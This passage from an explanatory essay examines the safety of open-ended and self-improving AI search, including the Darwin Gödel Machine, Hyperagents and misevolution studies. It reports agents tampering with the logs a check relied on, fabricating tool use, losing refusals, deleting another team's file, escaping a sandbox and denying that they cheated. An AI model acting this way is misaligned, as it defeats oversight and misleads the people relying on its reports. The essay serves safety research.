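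Kumar and colleagues avoided the problem of unfamiliar architecture by training a simple statistical model to predict, from a Core War program's code alone, what share of the 317 human-written warriors the program would beat or tie. The predictions accounted for 46% of the variation between programs (R² = 0.461), which is impressive because small changes in code can reverse the result of a battle. But the model doesn't explain the scores it predicts, and a neural network's behaviour depends on its learned connections as well as its code.

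Sheth and colleagues still treat interpretability for open-ended systems as a research direction in 2026. They suggest, among other things, requiring agents to explain their reasoning in ordinary language. That could help with agents built on language models, if the reasons they give are the real ones, but it is little help with an evolved controller that has no language.

### Finding new behaviour without the disasters

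Ecoffet and colleagues propose benchmarks for selective discovery, in which a search must find good solutions while avoiding catastrophic ones. They propose this because inspecting an agent after a trial is too late if the trial causes the damage.

The first adapts a 2015 system by Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Clune that uses MAP-Elites. The search is given a list of wanted cells and a list of forbidden ones, and chooses which designs to breed from. It must reach a high score in every wanted cell without discovering a high-scoring design for a forbidden one. Suppose each cell holds drawings of one kind of object, and the designer wants boats and bridges but no guns. The search might use the resemblance between rifles and pistols to avoid breeding from either. But closing off some cells may remove the stepping stones to others, and the benchmark would measure that loss.

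In the second, simpler benchmark, a novelty search must find as many new robot behaviours as possible without ever evaluating one that crashes into a wall. Crashes have to be recognised before they happen, and Lehman sees three ways to do this: an accurate model of the world, labelled examples of everything unsafe, or an overseer who steps in. Starting from a safe robot doesn't guarantee safety, since a mutation can make its controller unsafe.

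A clean record is also weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a search has tested 1,000 controllers without a crash. If each had the same probability p of crashing, independently of the rest, the chance of this record would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

The true crash rate could therefore be as high as 0.3%, or 30 crashes per 10,000 trials. Lowering this upper limit to one in a million would take about three million trials without a crash.

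Even this limit doesn't hold for novelty search, because its trials are neither independent nor alike. Each controller descends from earlier ones, and the search keeps selecting for new behaviour. The first 1,000 robots might all stop near the middle of a room. As more robots stop there, the search favours those that go further out, where the walls are.

A researcher could avoid this problem by treating a whole search as one trial. If 1,000 complete searches with different random seeds all finished without a crash, the 0.3% limit would apply to the chance of a crash somewhere in the next search of the same kind and length. Running that many searches is practical in a toy maze but hardly in a large system. Alternatively, the researcher could stop the search and test controllers drawn at random from the final archive. The limit would then cover that archive under those test conditions, but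 not its future offspring.

Sheth and colleagues list several remedies for future research, including keeping exploration within a small distance, ε, of behaviour known to be safe. The search will eventually run out of new things to find if the safe region never grows, but if the region grows with each success, many small steps can lead far from the original evidence. A predictor like the one for Core War could screen candidates before anyone runs them, but one that leaves more than half the variation unexplained is far too weak to rule out a catastrophe.

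### A second simulator in place of the world

Most of these experiments would take place in simulation, but Ecoffet and colleagues expect many of the near-term dangers to arise when agents move from simulation to the real world. The difference between the two, called the reality gap, is hard to study with an open-ended search because the search may need many robots at once. With a system like POET, somebody also has to build each newly invented obstacle course by hand.

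They suggest publishing a standard procedure with robots that other laboratories can easily build. A cheaper option is to train agents by running the search in one simulator, then test them in a more accurate one that stands in for reality. With POET, a researcher could change some of the physical constants, or rebuild the courses in a more realistic physics program, and see whether the walkers still reach the end. This could reveal walkers that depend on quirks of their training world, but it would miss any error that both simulators share, such as leaving out a kind of surface.

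Core War, a game in which programs called warriors fight each other, offers a rough parallel, though the warriors face unfamiliar opponents rather than unfamiliar physics. Kumar and colleagues evolved a specialist against each of 294 human-written warriors. Together, the specialists beat or tied 96.3% of the 294, but the average specialist beat or tied only 27.9%. Warriors evolved against a growing list of past winners coped better with opponents they had never met. By analogy, training walkers under several versions of the physics might help them keep walking when moved to the second simulator, but Core War experiments can't test this.

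The gripper fault in *SEAR* was a similar mismatch, and it shows how easily such a test could mislead. None of the 23 lines of agents, built on four models, discovered the fault. Repairing it allowed the Opus agent to succeed, but twelve repeat runs with the smaller Gemini-3.6-flash solved only 11 of 1,429 tasks even after the repair. A researcher who saw only the first results might have blamed the fault for every failure. The equivalent check in a two-simulator test would be to retrain the failed agents in the more accurate simulator, to see whether they had transferred badly or could never have done the task.

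## Do the predicted failures appear in real systems?

When Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman wrote their paper, most of the evidence for such failures was anecdotal. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) had collected 32 stories of evolving programs that surprised the people running them. In one, researchers used evolution to repair faulty programs, scoring each candidate by comparing its output with correct answers stored in text files. After several generations, many programs that were still broken had perfect scores, because one candidate had deleted the answer files and the scoring code gave full marks when there was nothing to compare.

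In another story, Charles Ofria wanted to study digital organisms without letting them get any faster at copying themselves. His system paused at every mutation, measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment, and removed any mutant that was faster than its parent. Copying speeds rose anyway, because the test environment always supplied the same inputs and some organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received them. Ofria varied the inputs, but organisms then evolved that used the tricks that sped up their copying only some of the time, so they often passed the test. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each lineage and removing fast organisms from the live population.

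Ofria's case is the more worrying of the two for open-ended search, because the organisms had no score to maximise. They competed to copy themselves, yet they evolved a way past a test meant to screen them. The collection can't show how common such failures are, since its organisers asked for surprises and picked the best from 90 submissions.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Clune later helped build a much more capable system of this general kind. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an archive of coding agents that rewrite their own code. The name comes from Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine makes the change and tests the result.

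Each agent consists of a language model and the code around it, which lets the model read, edit and run programs. The search rewrites the surrounding code but never the model. It starts with one simple agent and repeats these steps:

1. Pick a parent from the archive. A high score raises an agent's chances and having many children lowers them, but every agent has some chance.
2. Use the logs of the parent's past tests to propose one new feature.
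3. Have the parent write this feature into a copy of its own code. The edited copy is the child.
4. Test the child on 10 coding tasks, and on more if it does well.
5. Add the child to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if its score is low.

After 80 iterations over about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, compared with 20% for the first agent. The improvements were fairly mundane, such as a tool that replaces one passage of a file instead of the whole thing, and a routine that makes several attempts and picks the best. At two points in the best agent's ancestry, a child had scored lower than its parent. When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive and always built on the latest agent, the search did worse.

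Most of this gain seems to be real skill. The agent evolved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, a coding benchmark not used in its evolution, while the starting agent scored 14.2%. With a newer language model, the evolved agent solved 59.5% of a set of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19% for the starting agent using the same model.

The team ran all agents in sandboxes, isolated environments that limit what a program can access, and set strict time limits. Agents could change only their own Python code, and the archive recorded every change so that people could trace it. The team found no sign of harmful or malicious behaviour.

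### A perfect score for the wrong reason

The same team also tried the system on a safety problem. When its input grew very long, the language model sometimes reported using tools it hadn't used. For example, it would write that it had run a program's tests and they had all passed, when it hadn't run any. The team used the search to try to evolve agents that didn't do this.

On each of three tasks, an agent could earn up to 1 point for inventing no tool use and up to 1 more for actually using tools whenever it called the model. Its final score was the average across the tasks. Over 150 iterations, one agent reached 1.67, or 5 of the 6 possible points, by honest means. Its ancestors had become better at detecting invented tool use, and then at removing it from the output. Another agent scored a perfect 2.0 without solving the problem, by interfering with the records that the check relied on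 so that it no longer detected anything. The agent had been instructed to leave those records alone.

Zhang and colleagues call this objective hacking. In the 2020 paper's terms, it is a gap between the ideal objective (an agent that reports its actions truthfully) and the explicit incentive (a score computed from the agent's own logs). The search rewards whatever raises the score, so the agent need not have wanted to deceive anyone.

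The cheating agent was only two modifications away from the starting agent. Because the search favours parents with high scores, it would tend to select the cheating agent over the honest one. The team had hidden the checking code from the agents, and reports that objective hacking was more frequent when the code was visible. Hiding it therefore helped but didn't prevent the cheating, and people still had to read the changes to discover it. This was one run on three tasks, so it shows that the failure can happen but gives no useful estimate of how often.

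### When the improver can be edited

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a human-written procedure turns test logs into a proposed change, and the agents can't alter it. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, March 2026, revised November 2026), a follow-up also led by Jenny Zhang, removes this restriction. It combines two parts in one editable program, a task agent that does the work and a meta agent that rewrites both the task agent and itself. The language model, the tasks and the scoring stay fixed, as does the rule for choosing parents in the main experiments.

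One test asks an agent to predict whether a conference accepted an AI research paper. Over five runs of 100 iterations each, the median score on papers not used in the search rose from 0 to 0.71, compared with 0.63 for a hand-built reviewer. The zero is misleading because the first agent answered in the wrong format. In another test, which involved designing rewards to train a simulated four-legged robot, the score rose from 0.060 to 0.372. But a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted to each task scored 0.59 on predicting acceptance and 0.348 on designing rewards, and the differences were not statistically significant.

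For safety, it matters more whether the meta agents had become better at making improvements. The team tested this by moving them to a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems, and letting each produce up to 50 new task agents without changing itself. The median gain was 0.62, compared with 0 for the original meta agent. Moving only the evolved task agents produced a gain of 0.10, so most of the benefit came from how the evolved meta agents made changes. For instance, they had started to keep notes on earlier attempts and track which changes had helped.

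The advantage was much smaller in longer runs. In runs of 200 iterations on the grading task, where meta agents could also keep changing themselves, those that began with evolved agents scored 0.64 and those that began from scratch scored 0.61. The difference was again not significant. Zhang and colleagues accept that their results don't establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

Their safety measures resemble the earlier ones and include sandboxes, resource limits and full logs. They also hid the final test tasks from the agents, but note that an agent could still game the scores used during the search. They warn that such systems may eventually change faster than people can audit them, and that today's safeguards may then become strained or infeasible.

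They also say that keeping the scoring and parent selection fixed helps safety but limits self-improvement, and they suggest relaxing both in future work. Preliminary experiments already let agents change how the search selects parents. Given the objective-hacking case, fixed scoring seems to be the restriction most worth keeping, because an agent that could rewrite its own scoring could raise its score without tampering with its logs.

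### Safety lost along the way

An agent can also become less safe without cheating. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested agents that improve themselves by updating their model, memory, tools or workflow (the sequence of steps they follow). In the memory experiment, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large Chinese model, worked through SWE-bench for three rounds and wrote down strategies from its experience. The researchers then gave the agent harmful coding requests with and without these notes, keeping the model itself unchanged throughout.

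In a separate experiment, an automatic method spent 20 iterations improving the workflow of an agent built on a smaller model. The researchers also tried adding a short safety instruction to each system:

| Response to harmful coding requests | Before | After self-evolution | With safety instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: agent refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory: attack succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
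| Workflow: agent refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: attack succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The new workflow, which looked harmless, generated three answers independently and combined them. The combining step tended to prefer the most detailed answer, which could be the most harmful one when the request was harmful. For the memory result, a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the particular strategies from the effect of filling the model's input with coding advice. Either way, the benchmark rewarded working code and gave no credit for refusing a harmful request, so nothing in the process preserved the model's refusals.

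Safety can decline gradually or suddenly. Models that trained on their own data gradually became less safe, even when the data contained nothing openly harmful. A simulated customer-service agent behaved steadily for about 50 rounds of conversation, then granted one unreasonable refund, received a high rating and learned that refunds earn high ratings. By round 60, its safety had collapsed. A test at round 50 would have missed the collapse, much as in the certification failure that Sheth and colleagues describe.

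### How open-ended are these systems?

None of these recent systems is a fully open-ended search. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive and can build on mediocre agents, as MAP-Elites does, but it favours parents that do well on a fixed benchmark and does not reward novelty. Once an agent solved every task, the score could no longer separate better agents from worse ones. Zhang and colleagues say that a true open-ended process would not tie improvement to a single objective, and they suggest evolving the tasks along with the agents. The agents that Shao and colleagues tested are even less open-ended, since most of them only accumulate experience or optimise a score.

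The experiments therefore confirm a prediction about directed search more than one about open-ended search. They show that agents which rewrite themselves can exploit a flawed measure, and can lose safe behaviour that the measure doesn't cover. But they don't test the problem of indirectness, because the designers stated the result they wanted as a score. Ofria's organisms are still better evidence of that problem than the newer systems, despite being far simpler. This gap in the evidence isn't reassuring, because the team recognised the false perfect score by checking the agent against a stated goal, and an open-ended search may not have one.

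### Do newer models still cheat?

The Darwin Gödel Machine ran on a language model from 2024, and the best current models cheat much less. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks across 25 scenarios. In December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of the 20 models, cheating in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the results, gives rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

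Cheating here includes more than fooling a scorer. In an example from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using.

Even a rate of 0.8% could matter in a long search. Suppose each new agent had an independent 0.8% chance of containing a cheat. The chance of at least one cheat in 80 iterations would be:

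1 − (1 − 0.008)⁸⁰ ≈ 0.47

Over 150 iterations it would be about 0.70. Gray Swan's scenarios don't involve agents rewriting themselves, so the true figure could be much higher or lower. But a search that keeps high scorers can build on a successful cheat after finding it only once.

The rate also depends heavily on the situation. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. When agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would count, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too. Rejecting the cheat did little to deter cheating, as 34% still cheated after seeing one that an AI reviewer had turned down. The habit also carried over to new problems with no earlier work to look at, where the cheating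 rate was 70% among agents that had previously seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those that had seen an empty record.

Vaid studied teams of agents, not open-ended search. But an archive is also a shared record, and a hyperagent's meta agent can read all of it. Keeping failed designs as possible stepping stones might therefore spread cheats that reviewers had caught. A designer may need to hide or delete some entries, even though that would weaken the search.

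Sandboxes are also only a partial safeguard. InternetUA reported that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. The same month, Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models tested by the UK's AI Security Institute had cheated on cybersecurity tasks. Most would not admit it when asked, which is a problem for any overseer who relies on an agent's own account.

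### Should anyone build them?

Clune has continued to warn about these dangers and has co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, which aims to build self-improving AI. The company launched publicly in May 2026 with $650 million in funding, fewer than 30 employees and no product, according to The Next Web's *A four-month-old startup just raised $650 million to build AI* (2026). In July it agreed to a $410 million computing deal with Amazon's cloud business. In Amazon's press release (2026), Recursive's chief executive, Richard Socher, said that the company's automated research system could already outperform years of human optimisation.

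In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, Clune argues that the likely benefits, including cures for all diseases and great abundance, outweigh the risks. Clune also believes that humanity will inevitably build self-improving AI, so people who care about safety should help build it. Open-ended methods can also make AI safer. For example, Rainbow Teaming generates a wide variety of prompts designed to make a model misbehave, so that developers can find and fix its weaknesses.

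The third reason has some support in the systems above, since the search that produced a cheat also produced an agent that fabricated tool use less often. But finding many flaws doesn't show that none are left, and developers still need a reliable way to tell a repair from a cheat. The argument from inevitability is weaker. Even if somebody will eventually build such a system, a well-funded company may build it sooner and leave less time for safety research. The argument is a good reason to work on safety, but it doesn't by itself justify working on self-improvement.

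One argument for settling safety before deployment is that later repairs have worked poorly. In experiments by Shao and colleagues, the memory agent's refusal rate fell by 45 percentage points, and a safety instruction recovered only 12.5 of them. Extra safety training for one self-trained model raised its rate of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original rate.

Developers could instead check safety throughout the process and stop when it declines. In *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) recommend tracking safety violations and lost abilities at every iteration. Where an AI model judges the results, they recommend using a different judge for the final evaluation from the one that guided the search. In the essay, Clune promises that the company will prioritise safety and expand its safety work as the technology grows more powerful,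 but he doesn't name a test result that would make the company stop.
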